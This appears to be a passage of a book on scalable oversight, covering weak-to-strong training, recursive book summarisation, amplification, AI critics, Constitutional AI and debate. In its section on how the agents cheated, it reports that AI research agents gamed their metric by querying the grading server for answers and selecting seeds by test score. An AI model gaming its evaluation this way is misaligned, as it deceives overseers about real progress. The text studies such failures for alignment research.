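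The poor result on reward modelling matters most for alignment. If people are the weak teachers in RLHF, a reward model that recovers a tenth of the gap will share most of their blind spots. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF without further improvements will probably scale poorly to systems beyond human ability. They measured only the reward models' accuracy and didn't train a policy against them, so their results don't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the remaining errors, as happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

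### Why a student can beat its labels

A teacher might label film reviews as positive or negative and get most of the sarcastic ones wrong. A student that has read millions of reviews already represents whether the writer liked the film, and it can match most of the teacher's labels by using that representation. To match the rest, it would also have to learn when the teacher misses sarcasm, which takes more training. If training stops early enough, the student labels the sarcastic reviews correctly even though its teacher didn't.

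The results partly support this explanation. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students, although a larger network has more capacity to learn them. But students still learned some errors, especially when trained for longer. In reward modelling with a large gap between the models, accuracy often rose and then fell before one full pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 0.15 to the PGR, but finding the peak required the correct labels.

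Weak-to-strong generalisation is an unusual answer to outer alignment because it works only when the student fails to learn the teacher's mistakes, even though its training objective is to match the teacher's labels. A student that achieved this objective perfectly would reproduce every mistake and have a PGR of 0.

The confidence loss changes the objective so that the student has less reason to copy mistakes:

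L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x)).

Here f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" on question x, f_w(x) is the teacher's, and f̂(x) is f(x) rounded to 0 or 1. CE is the cross-entropy, the same log loss as in behaviour cloning. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training uses 0.3 as the target, while the confidence loss with α = 0.75 uses 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its disagreement. This helps if the student is usually right when the two disagree, but it also reinforces the student's mistakes. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training. Using it also requires knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes", so it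 doesn't extend easily to open-ended writing.

Training on weak labels can also improve the student's internal representations more than its answers show. On some of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels to read the student's internal activity reached 72% accuracy before the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, and a new probe reached 78% afterward. This was clearly better than the student's own answers. Fine-tuning the student on correct labels gave 82%.

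### Measuring the gain by disagreement

Charikar et al. (2024) proved that, under some conditions, the student's gain equals its disagreement with the teacher. Li and Cai generalize this result in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) and make the reason for it clear. They measure every error as an average squared difference and study linear students, which learn a weighted sum of fixed features.

Some of the teacher's errors fit a pattern that the student's features can represent, and the student copies them. It can't represent the rest, so it filters them out. If the student is able to represent the truth, then

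teacher's error = student's error + disagreement between them.

Suppose the teacher's error is 25, of which the student can represent 9. The student's error is then 9, and its improvement of 16 equals the amount by which it differs from the teacher.

A developer can measure disagreement without any correct answers, but can use it to check a student that nobody is able to grade only if the student can represent the truth. A student that can't also filters out part of what the teacher got right. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the inputs, the teacher's labels and the student's predictions are all the same, but the student's error is 3 lower than the teacher's in one case and 1 higher in the other. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations of a lost chess game, a developer can't tell which case is real by collecting more observations of the same kind.

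A developer can use correct labels to choose among several teachers, and Li and Cai prove that it may not take many. The number needed depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, not on how complex the students' features are. They also show that the most accurate teacher doesn't always produce the best student. In one pair of examples, the teachers have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 or 6 depending on whether it can represent the teachers' largest mistake.

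### Pre-training and the number of labels

If the student's advantage comes from what it already represents, it should disappear when the student has had little pre-training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B that developers had saved while training the models. They trained each snapshot to judge which answers are more helpful or less harmful, using labels from a model with about a billion parameters.

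Weak-to-strong generalisation essentially failed for the earliest snapshots, including about the first 15 of Pythia, then improved with more pre-training and levelled off. On the harmlessness task, the accuracy of a linear probe on each Pythia snapshot explained about 90% of the variation in how well the student did. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that weak labels mostly bring out what the student already learned in pre-training.

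In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove that this can happen in a small network. Their student has already learned roughly where to look for the feature that matters, and weak labels are enough for it to find the feature. The student also keeps what it has learned about other tasks, as long as enough of the network's neurons serve those tasks. Their experiments use only synthetic data.

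A student can also outperform its teacher without pre-training. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), teacher and student are linear regressions with the same features and training rule, and neither is pre-trained. The student can beat the teacher if it trains on the right number of the teacher's labels. With too few, it doesn't learn enough about the task, and with too many, it reproduces the teacher's noise. In some of the paper's cases, two separate ranges of label counts work.

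Developers could easily exceed the upper limit on teacher-labelled examples, because a small model's labels cost almost nothing. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and others, which found that adding more of these examples eventually removed the gain, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher.

### Selecting labels to trust

A developer can also keep only the labels that are probably right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether each of the teacher's answers was correct. The network's input is the teacher's internal activity at the end of the answer, which can contain signs of an error that don't appear in the answer's stated confidence. The student then trains only on the answers that the network rates most likely to be correct.

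For general-knowledge questions, they trained the small network on one set of exam questions and used it on five other sets. The selected labels were about 98% correct, although the teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, got 52.6% of test questions right. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 87.1% after training on these labels and 87.0% after training on correct ones. Of eight teacher-student pairs, five had results statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels, and one did significantly better.

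The method needs correct labels for a related task, so the supervision isn't entirely weak. It also worked less well when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. This limits its use for work that people can't judge, because the nearest task with reliable labels may be quite different.

The same results show a weakness of PGR. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 79.4% before training on any labels. That score is already a PGR of 0.78 by the 2023 formula, and plain training on randomly chosen weak labels raises it to 0.97. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement from the untrained student's score, which gives the same plain training a value of 0.87. A high PGR may reflect the student's initial ability more than the training method.

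### Nine agents work on the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents looked for better weak-to-strong methods. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, which resembles the reward modelling that had produced poor results in 2023.

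Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000.

The agents proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and shared their results on a forum. Each began with a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did worse, though they still reached almost three times the human result, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A fixed workflow also made them less effective.

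The comparison between the agents and the two researchers is uneven, because the researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working time. The comparison shows that the existing methods left a lot of room for improvement, but it is weaker evidence of how the agents compare with people who have the same freedom and resources.

### A method that scored 0.93

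Wen and colleagues don't say which method reached 0.97. The best one they describe scored 0.93 and works as follows:

1. Show the student each pair of answers in both orders. Train a probe to find a pattern in the student's internal activity that reverses when the answers change places, as a judgement of which one is better should.
2. Compare the probe's verdicts with the teacher's labels. Give an example a high weight if they agree and at least one of them is confident, and a very low weight if they disagree.
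3. Train the student briefly on the teacher's labels, choosing examples with high weights more often.
4. Make small random changes to the student's weights and move towards the changes that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the order is reversed. This step uses no labels.
5. Repeat the process with 16 random seeds, discard the most extreme predictions and combine the rest.

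In step 4, suppose the student gives the first answer a 90% chance of being better. After the answers swap places, it should give the answer that is now first a 10% chance, which earns a consistency score of 1. If it gives 90% again, it is favouring whichever answer comes first, and it scores 0.2. The program multiplies this score by a measure of confidence, because a student that always gives 50% is perfectly consistent but never identifies the better answer.

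Another of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example and combines each label with the student's own prediction. Suppose the student gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher's label favors B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, A still has about a 61% chance of being better. If the teacher is right 80% of the time, that chance falls to about 37%. The student trains on these revised labels, and the program then updates its estimates and repeats the process.

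### Other tasks and a larger model

The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to two new tasks: judging the correctness of mathematics solutions and of programs. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

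Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat answers were more helpful. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but in the research post it is the one that treats the teacher's labels as unreliable evidence. Wen and colleagues think it failed because the model's own preferences, which they read from a single "A" or "B", were too weak to correct the labels. Letting the model reason before it chose might have worked better, but they haven't tested this.

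### How the agents cheated

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. In programming, agents ran the code against tests and sorted programs by which language model had probably written them, since some models made more mistakes than others.

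Other shortcuts used the server that graded the agents' predictions. An agent could find the correct answer to a test question by changing its prediction for that question, submitting everything again and seeing whether the PGR went up. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the one with the highest score and used it to train the next generation.

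The researchers hadn't predicted any of these shortcuts, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the results where its researchers caught a shortcut, and it says the shortcuts don't invalidate the study.

### What the scoring server provided

The scoring server is also the main reason to be cautious about results that involved no cheating. It held the correct answers, and the agents used its scores for 800 hours to decide which ideas to keep. The correct labels therefore influenced the choice of method, even though the student never trained on them directly. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set effectively became a validation set, which is data that researchers use to choose between methods. After that much selection, the figure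 of 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on new data.

A person supervising a more capable system has no such server. Given nine training methods from nine agents, that person couldn't tell which had produced the most accurate student. Burns and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. They also checked their results against correct answers many times while developing their methods, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

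Developers could choose a method on tasks with known answers and then use it on tasks where nobody knows the answers. The tests on mathematics, code and Sonnet 4 are therefore better evidence than the 0.97 figure, and their results are mixed. Li and Cai's result suggests that a few correct labels from the new task might help a lot, but it covers a simpler problem, choosing between teachers for a linear student.

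### Training without labels

If the student already represents the answer, the teacher may not have to label anything. In unsupervised elicitation, which Wen and others developed in 2025, a model trains on labels it produced itself. One of the four methods that the researchers tuned in the 2026 study worked this way. It started with the answers the student gave before training, and it scored at most 0.23 on the chat task.

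The method that scored 0.93 still used the teacher, but much of its training signal came from consistency. Its probe finds a pattern that divides the answers into two groups, though consistency alone can't show which group is better. The program chooses the interpretation that agrees with most of the teacher's labels, so even a poor teacher is enough to settle this if it is right more often than wrong. Without any teacher, the student's preferences could be exactly reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann's example of Anna has the same ambiguity, since she might have wanted to lose.

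A search for a confident and consistent pattern in a model could also find popular belief instead of the truth. A model trained on a great deal of human writing probably represents what most people would say about a question, as well as what is true. People often hold common opinions confidently, and those opinions needn't change when two answers are given in the opposite order.

### Predicting what the teacher would say

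This is close to the main objection to weak-to-strong generalisation, which comes from work by Christiano, Cotra and Xu on eliciting latent knowledge. They studied how to get a model to report what it has learned when people can't check the report, even under worst-case assumptions. They worried that training on human labels might produce a "human simulator", a model that predicts what a person would say instead of giving its own best answer.

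Suppose people watch videos of the simulated robot hand and label whether it has grasped the object. The student can work out where the hand is, so it could learn either to report whether the hand is holding the object or to predict the label. The two rules give the same answers on clear videos. But when the hand is between the camera and the object, people label it a grasp even if the hand isn't holding the object, so only the second rule matches the data. More training on these labels makes the second rule (the human simulator) more likely, and its answers look right to everyone who checks them.

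In the 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, but this may not hold for future systems. Burns and colleagues point out that their students had not been pre-trained to predict small models' mistakes. A future system that learns from human text will have had much practice predicting what people say, so human mistakes may be much easier for it to copy. When Burns and colleagues varied the teacher's errors artificially, students generalised less well if the errors were easy to imitate, though the confidence loss could still help.

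"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" concedes a second difference from the real problem, which is that the students' pre-training text probably contained questions like those in the tests, along with good human answers. Nobody has written down the answers that only a superhuman system could give, so a system's knowledge of them might be harder to bring out. To check this, the paper used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to teach a model that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, the student reached 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. The effect therefore doesn't require the student to have seen labelled examples before, but the check is only partial because people can recognise everything in those images.

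Human teachers are also likely to be most reliable on easy questions. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles and tested them on puzzles of all difficulty levels. Average performance improved, but on the hardest puzzles the models did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. Burns and colleagues see better supervision as a complement to their approach. A teacher who could label more of the hard cases correctly, perhaps after hearing two AIs debate the answer, would leave the student with fewer of the teacher's errors to correct.

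## Giving the teacher AI assistants: summarising whole books

Weak-to-strong training does not improve the teacher and relies on the student to correct the labels. Another approach is to give the teacher AI assistants so that it produces better labels.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried this at OpenAI with novels. Their labellers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it. Somebody who hasn't read the book can't tell whether a summary is accurate or leaves out something important. Wu and colleagues therefore divided the work so that people could train the model without reading whole books. Each piece of feedback took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book.

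### Splitting the book

A simple program cuts the book into passages, preferably at chapter breaks or gaps in the text. The model summarises each passage, the program joins several of these summaries in order, and the model summarises the result. This continues until only one summary is left.

| Level | What the model reads | Longest summary allowed | Tasks in a typical book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
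| Bottom | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| Second | 10 to 13 summaries from the bottom level | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| Higher | Up to 8 summaries from the level below | 384 tokens | A few |

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model's input also includes as many of the preceding summaries as will fit. A single model can do every task because they all have the same form.

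### Training at each level

Training followed much the same steps as InstructGPT's, first on summaries that labellers wrote, then on their comparisons of the model's own summaries. Labellers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage at the bottom level, 4 to write a summary of it and 1.5 to compare two summaries.

At higher levels, the model assisted the labeller, who read the model's summaries from the level below instead of the book and judged the new summary only against them. At the top level, the labeller read a few pages rather than the whole novel.

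Wu and colleagues started with the opening passages of each book, then added the first task on the second level, and only later used the whole tree. If the lower summaries are bad, the tasks above them are hardly worth labelling. Retraining also changes the summaries that are given to the higher levels, so the model keeps receiving inputs unlike those it trained on. The cloned karts had the same problem.

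The reward for each summary counted only towards that summary, so, as in MONA, the model couldn't gain from an early step that set up a later trick. But it also got no credit for keeping a small clue that became important 200 pages later.

### Ratings from people who had read the books

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books published in 2020, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two labellers read each book and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

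Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but human summaries were much better on average. Among the models with 175 billion parameters, those trained by reinforcement learning clearly did better than those trained only to imitate labellers.

Models trained only on the openings of books did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. More training on the full tree made the largest model worse, and Wu and colleagues couldn't establish why. One possibility is that feedback at the higher levels was less reliable, since labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they read were confusing.

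These ratings show that people who haven't read a book can train a model to write a plausible summary of it. They don't show how much better the summaries would have been if those people had read the whole book, because no model was trained on feedback from people who had.

### What gets lost between the pieces

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. Only the rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, and the model summarised the passage as a marriage proposal. A labeller who saw only that passage could easily accept the summary. A labeller at the next level would see only the summary and have no reason to doubt the proposal.

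Other information disappears because no single passage makes it look important. A detail in a mystery may matter only once the reader knows who did it. Resentment between two characters can be the main theme of a book but build up through remarks that are each too minor for a chapter summary. Labellers most often complained that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

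Some of these errors probably occurred because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, but people still take a long time to read one, so judging the summary remains slow.

The tree helps a person check a summary's claims by tracing a suspicious event down to the original passage, but they can't trace something the summary left out. Wu and colleagues also tried giving the model a question about the book at every level, to guide what it included. By their own marking, this produced correct answers to 29 of 100 questions, while the ordinary summaries contained the answer to only 10. However, the model has to go through the whole book again for each question.

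### Iterated amplification

The book study is a special case of iterated amplification, a scheme from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). A person H answers questions with help from copies of the learner X, and together they should answer better than either would alone. X then learns to give those answers by itself, a step often called distillation, and the process repeats.

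Four processes run at the same time:

1. H receives a question and asks X a series of simpler ones. After seeing X's answers, H answers the original question. The program records each decision H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H's part of the work, which is choosing the simpler questions and combining the answers.
3. H′ and X answer many more questions together, without H.
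4. X learns to predict those answers directly from the questions.

At first X answers at random, so H can rely only on their own ability. X then learns to answer the questions that H can answer unaided. With X's help, H can answer slightly harder ones, which X learns to answer in turn, and so on.

One of the test tasks is like following a card through a deck of 64 that somebody shuffles the same way each time. The question might be where the card in position 5 will be after 40 shuffles. H asks X where it will be after 20, and then where a card in that position will be after another 20. If X can handle 20 shuffles, the pair can therefore handle 40. H can look up the effect of a single shuffle, which is enough to answer questions about two or three shuffles at the start. X then learns to handle up to 7, 15, 31 and finally 63.

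The other four tasks were also artificial, such as finding the shortest path through a network. X learned all five nearly as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. H had to split 6,000 to 24,000 questions per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

But H was a program in these experiments, and its designers already knew how to split each problem. OpenAI said at the time that using a real person would introduce complications. The results show that the loop can be stable and efficient without correct answers to learn from, but the experiments didn't test whether people can split up the problems they care about.

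AlphaZero also learns from an improved version of itself, its network combined with a search, but the rules of chess determine who won. In iterated amplification, only the way H asks questions and combines the results defines a good answer. When H compares two designs for a transit system, X can estimate the costs and waiting times, but H decides how much money a shorter wait is worth. X is supposed to learn these value judgements along with the facts.

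### A person consulting copies of themselves

If every round of training worked perfectly, X would approach an imaginary setup that Christiano called "Humans Consulting HCH" (HCH). In it, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that responds exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. In effect, the person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies.

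Suppose each copy asks ten questions and the tree goes five levels down. The tree then contains 111,111 copies of the person, including the one at the top. If each works for 15 minutes, they work about 28,000 hours in total, or 14 years of full-time work.

People disagree about whether this is as good as one person thinking for 14 years. Optimists expect that a huge team of copies of someone who has never drafted a contract could draft one as well as an expert, by working out each clause and its possible consequences separately. Sceptics reply that a scientist may need years of practice to hold an entire hypothesis in mind, and no copy gets more than 15 minutes. The copies also can't replace experiments when the answer depends on a fact about the world that none of them knows.

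### Assistants that help judge

In recursive reward modelling, the assistants help the user evaluate the learner's work instead of producing an answer for the learner to copy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an AI system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so assistants summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop and check the grammar. The user rates the novel with this help, and the ratings train the writer as in RLHF. The user has already trained the assistants in the same way to do these simpler tasks.

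Leike and colleagues consider this a form of iterated amplification that uses a learned reward instead of answers to imitate. As in ordinary RLHF, the writer can therefore produce better novels than the person and assistants could, but it can also exploit anything they fail to notice.

The scheme assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. This assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no answer, which is as hard to check as to give, though Leike and colleagues think that also asking for an explanation usually solves the problem. The assistants must also cover everything that matters. If none of them reports on whether the dialogue is dull, the writer can produce dull dialogue without losing reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI system propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions, but the second system could overlook the same things as the first.

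### Critics for summaries

An assistant can be as simple as a model that points out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to imitate people's summaries of some aspect of a text and their criticisms of such summaries. They then asked labellers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some labellers also saw eight criticisms written by the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

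The labellers might have found more criticisms only because they accepted false ones. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot, and record the flaw. The same people later judged whether the labellers' criticisms were valid.

| Measure | Without the critic | With the critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's summaries in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
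| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that labellers found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms of misleading summaries judged valid | 73% | 71% |

The critic therefore helped labellers find more real flaws, and the share of false alarms changed little. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and the labellers still missed over half of the planted ones.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they improved even faster at criticising their own summaries. However, Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that criticism was catching up with the models' ability to tell good answers from bad. A model could rate an answer as unlikely to be sound without being able to explain to a person what was wrong with it.

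### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. They used RLHF, which raises the problem of how raters can judge criticism of code they don't fully understand.

The solution was to have contractors insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. Each bug had to be hard enough that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The same contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew about at least one real bug, they could easily see which critiques had found it. A critic trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

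CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. ChatGPT also outperformed them without being trained for this task. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues note that better human reviewers surely exist, but these reviewers were typical of the people who supplied ChatGPT's training data.

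The critics also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters far more often than people did. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques did it even less and caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, but they still raised more false alarms than people working without a critic.

False alarms are hard to eliminate because a critic that makes more claims will find more real bugs as well as more imaginary ones. The developers could adjust this by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

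reward model score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best training data.

They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem and a person checked it, the person substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second labeller gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem.

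None of these tests trained a new assistant on the improved ratings. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better assistant. But they warn that a critic could replace people's varied mistakes with a consistent bias, which reinforcement learning exploits much more easily than random mistakes.

### A teacher made of written principles

In Constitutional AI, a model replaces the human rater for part of the training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (*Constitutional AI*, 2022) used this method at Anthropic to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers. People supplied about ten principles in ordinary English, called the "constitution", and a few worked examples, but they did not label which answers were harmful.

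The first stage starts with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. An automated prompt then instructs the model to identify what is harmful about its answer, and it replies that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. The model then rewrites its answer to advise against doing so. After several rounds of criticism and revision, each using a randomly chosen principle, the developers fine-tune a model on the final answers.

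The second stage is RLHF with an AI rater. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and the rater chooses the one that better fits a principle. The reward model trains on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The new assistant also explained its objections where the earlier one had often been evasive. Part of this gain may come from better instructions. The crowdworkers who supplied the earlier labels had rewarded evasive answers, while those who judged the new assistant were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

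With a constitution, designers go back to writing part of the objective by hand. The designer of the table-clearing robot couldn't define "still eating" in code, but a principle can forbid taking plates from people who are still eating, because a language model can interpret that phrase fairly well. People can also read and debate ten principles, which they can't do with tens of thousands of labels. The rest of the objective depends on how the model interprets the principles. Bai and colleagues also chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought that a wider group of people should revise them.

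By 2026, developers were using AI feedback for much more than harmlessness. For example, Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe included a judge model, and DeepSeek-V4 graded its own answers.

### Tasks that people can't split

The main objection to amplification is that some tasks may not divide into parts a person can judge. Christiano and colleagues reply that the division doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of X working together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them and start the next round more capable. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with problems that a human team couldn't divide up.

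Repeated improvement can still level off. If the first round adds 10 points to a test score and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn how to split each task instead of following a fixed rule. That might have kept the dance in *Pride and Prejudice* with its context, but it wouldn't necessarily help with a theme spread thinly across the whole book.

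### Errors that build up

An answer that depends on many smaller ones can fail if any of them is wrong. Suppose every question splits in two, each answer at the bottom level is right 99% of the time, and one error ruins the result. With five levels of splitting there are 32 bottom-level answers, and the final answer is right about 72% of the time. With ten levels there are 1,024, and the final answer is almost never right. The problem was milder in the book summaries, but ratings were still lower for whole books than for any of the separate tasks.

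Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors would accumulate in recursive reward modelling. They suggest using groups of assistants, or training some to look for and correct mistakes. In the ten-level example, asking each bottom question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the success rate to about 74% if the errors were independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

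### Assistants with the same blind spots

Saunders and colleagues trained one network to both write and criticise summaries, so that the critic could recognise any flaw the writer could. This helps when the writer produces convincing answers that it could recognise as wrong, but not when the network can't recognise the mistake. For example, if the model has learned a false fact about a drug, it may recommend the drug and then approve the recommendation.

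A critic from another developer might catch more errors, though different models' errors are often correlated too. People can add independent knowledge, as CriticGPT's users did when they rejected some of its comments, but only on questions where they still know something the models don't.

Christiano and colleagues argue that coordinating copies of X is easier than managing a human team, because the copies are trained only to answer the question they are given and have no office politics. This argument assumes that the training worked. If X has learned some other goal, every assistant the person consults has learned it too.

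### Keeping the first teacher's values

The case for trusting a long series of assistants resembles a proof by induction. The person can check the first assistant directly. If a trustworthy assistant always helps to train a trustworthy successor, every later one is trustworthy too. Leike and colleagues make this argument assuming that errors stay bounded and that reward modelling works at each step.

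The person also does a smaller share of the work each time, as the assistants take over more of the details. Hubinger describes a version that adds a safeguard: the person and the current model together inspect the model as it changes during training. They might catch a change while it is still small. But because the model helps inspect itself, a fault that also affects how it reports on itself could go unnoticed.

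In a critique on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to Christiano's plan as a whole, saying that its answers to particular problems tend to make others worse and that he can't see any single version that avoids them all. The book study has a small example of this trade-off. Labellers who could go back to the novel would catch the mistaken marriage proposal, but the more they had to read, the closer they would get to the 12 hours the method was meant to save.

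## Letting two AIs argue before the teacher: debate experiments

In the book study, a labeller who saw only the chapter summary had no reason to doubt the marriage proposal it described. A second AI system that has read the chapter could argue against the summary by quoting the lines that show the speaker wants a dance. The labeller could then settle the question by reading those lines instead of the whole chapter.

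*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two copies of a model answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and reinforcement learning rewards the winner. After training, users need only the model's opening answer and can skip the debate.

### One path through the argument

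In an example from Irving and colleagues, the judge is a person who asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

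Each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge follows a single path through a tree of arguments that would be far too large to read. The judge doesn't have to compare the beaches, prices and weather of every destination. Similarly, a Go novice can find out which of two moves is better by letting two strong players finish the game and counting the score.

For this to work, refuting one of the opponent's points has to be enough to win, even if the opponent made several. A debater who switches to a new answer also loses. Both rules would seem harsh in a conversation between people, who are supposed to learn from each other. But the debaters choose their own answers, and may choose the same one, so the game doesn't force either of them to lie.

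The proposal works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, honesty is the best way to win, and training should make the debaters honest. Irving and colleagues treat this assumption as something to test. They worry, among other things, that a judge who already believes a false statement may keep believing it whatever the debater arguing against it says.

### What a limited judge can settle

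Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. Such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions alone, but it can also check solutions from others that it couldn't have found itself, such as a completed timetable.

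In a debate, Alice can win if she has a statement x₁ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₂), she has another statement x₃, and so on, until the judge H accepts her answer to the question q:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

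Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can settle so much. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to split her total into one count for the numbers up to 7 and another for 8 to 15. The true counts are four and two, so at least one of hers is wrong. She says four and three, and Bob challenges the three. She then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the two. She claims one prime in 12 and 13 and another in 14 and 15, and Bob challenges the second claim. Alice now has to say which of 14 and 15 is prime. If she picks 15, the judge divides it by 3 and Bob wins.

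The judge has done four additions and checked one number. Forty rounds of halving would be enough for all the numbers up to a trillion. If Alice gives the correct total at the start, Bob has no false half to challenge.

The theorem shows that a weak judge doesn't in principle limit what debate can teach, but it assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real models to reach all of PSPACE.

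### Six pixels of a digit

They also tried debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network trained to recognise a digit from six of its non-zero pixels, chosen at random. Without debate, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players who could see the whole image argued for different digits, one true and one false, and took turns revealing pixels until each had shown three. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the player arguing for the false digit could choose misleading ones. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits better fit the revealed pixels.

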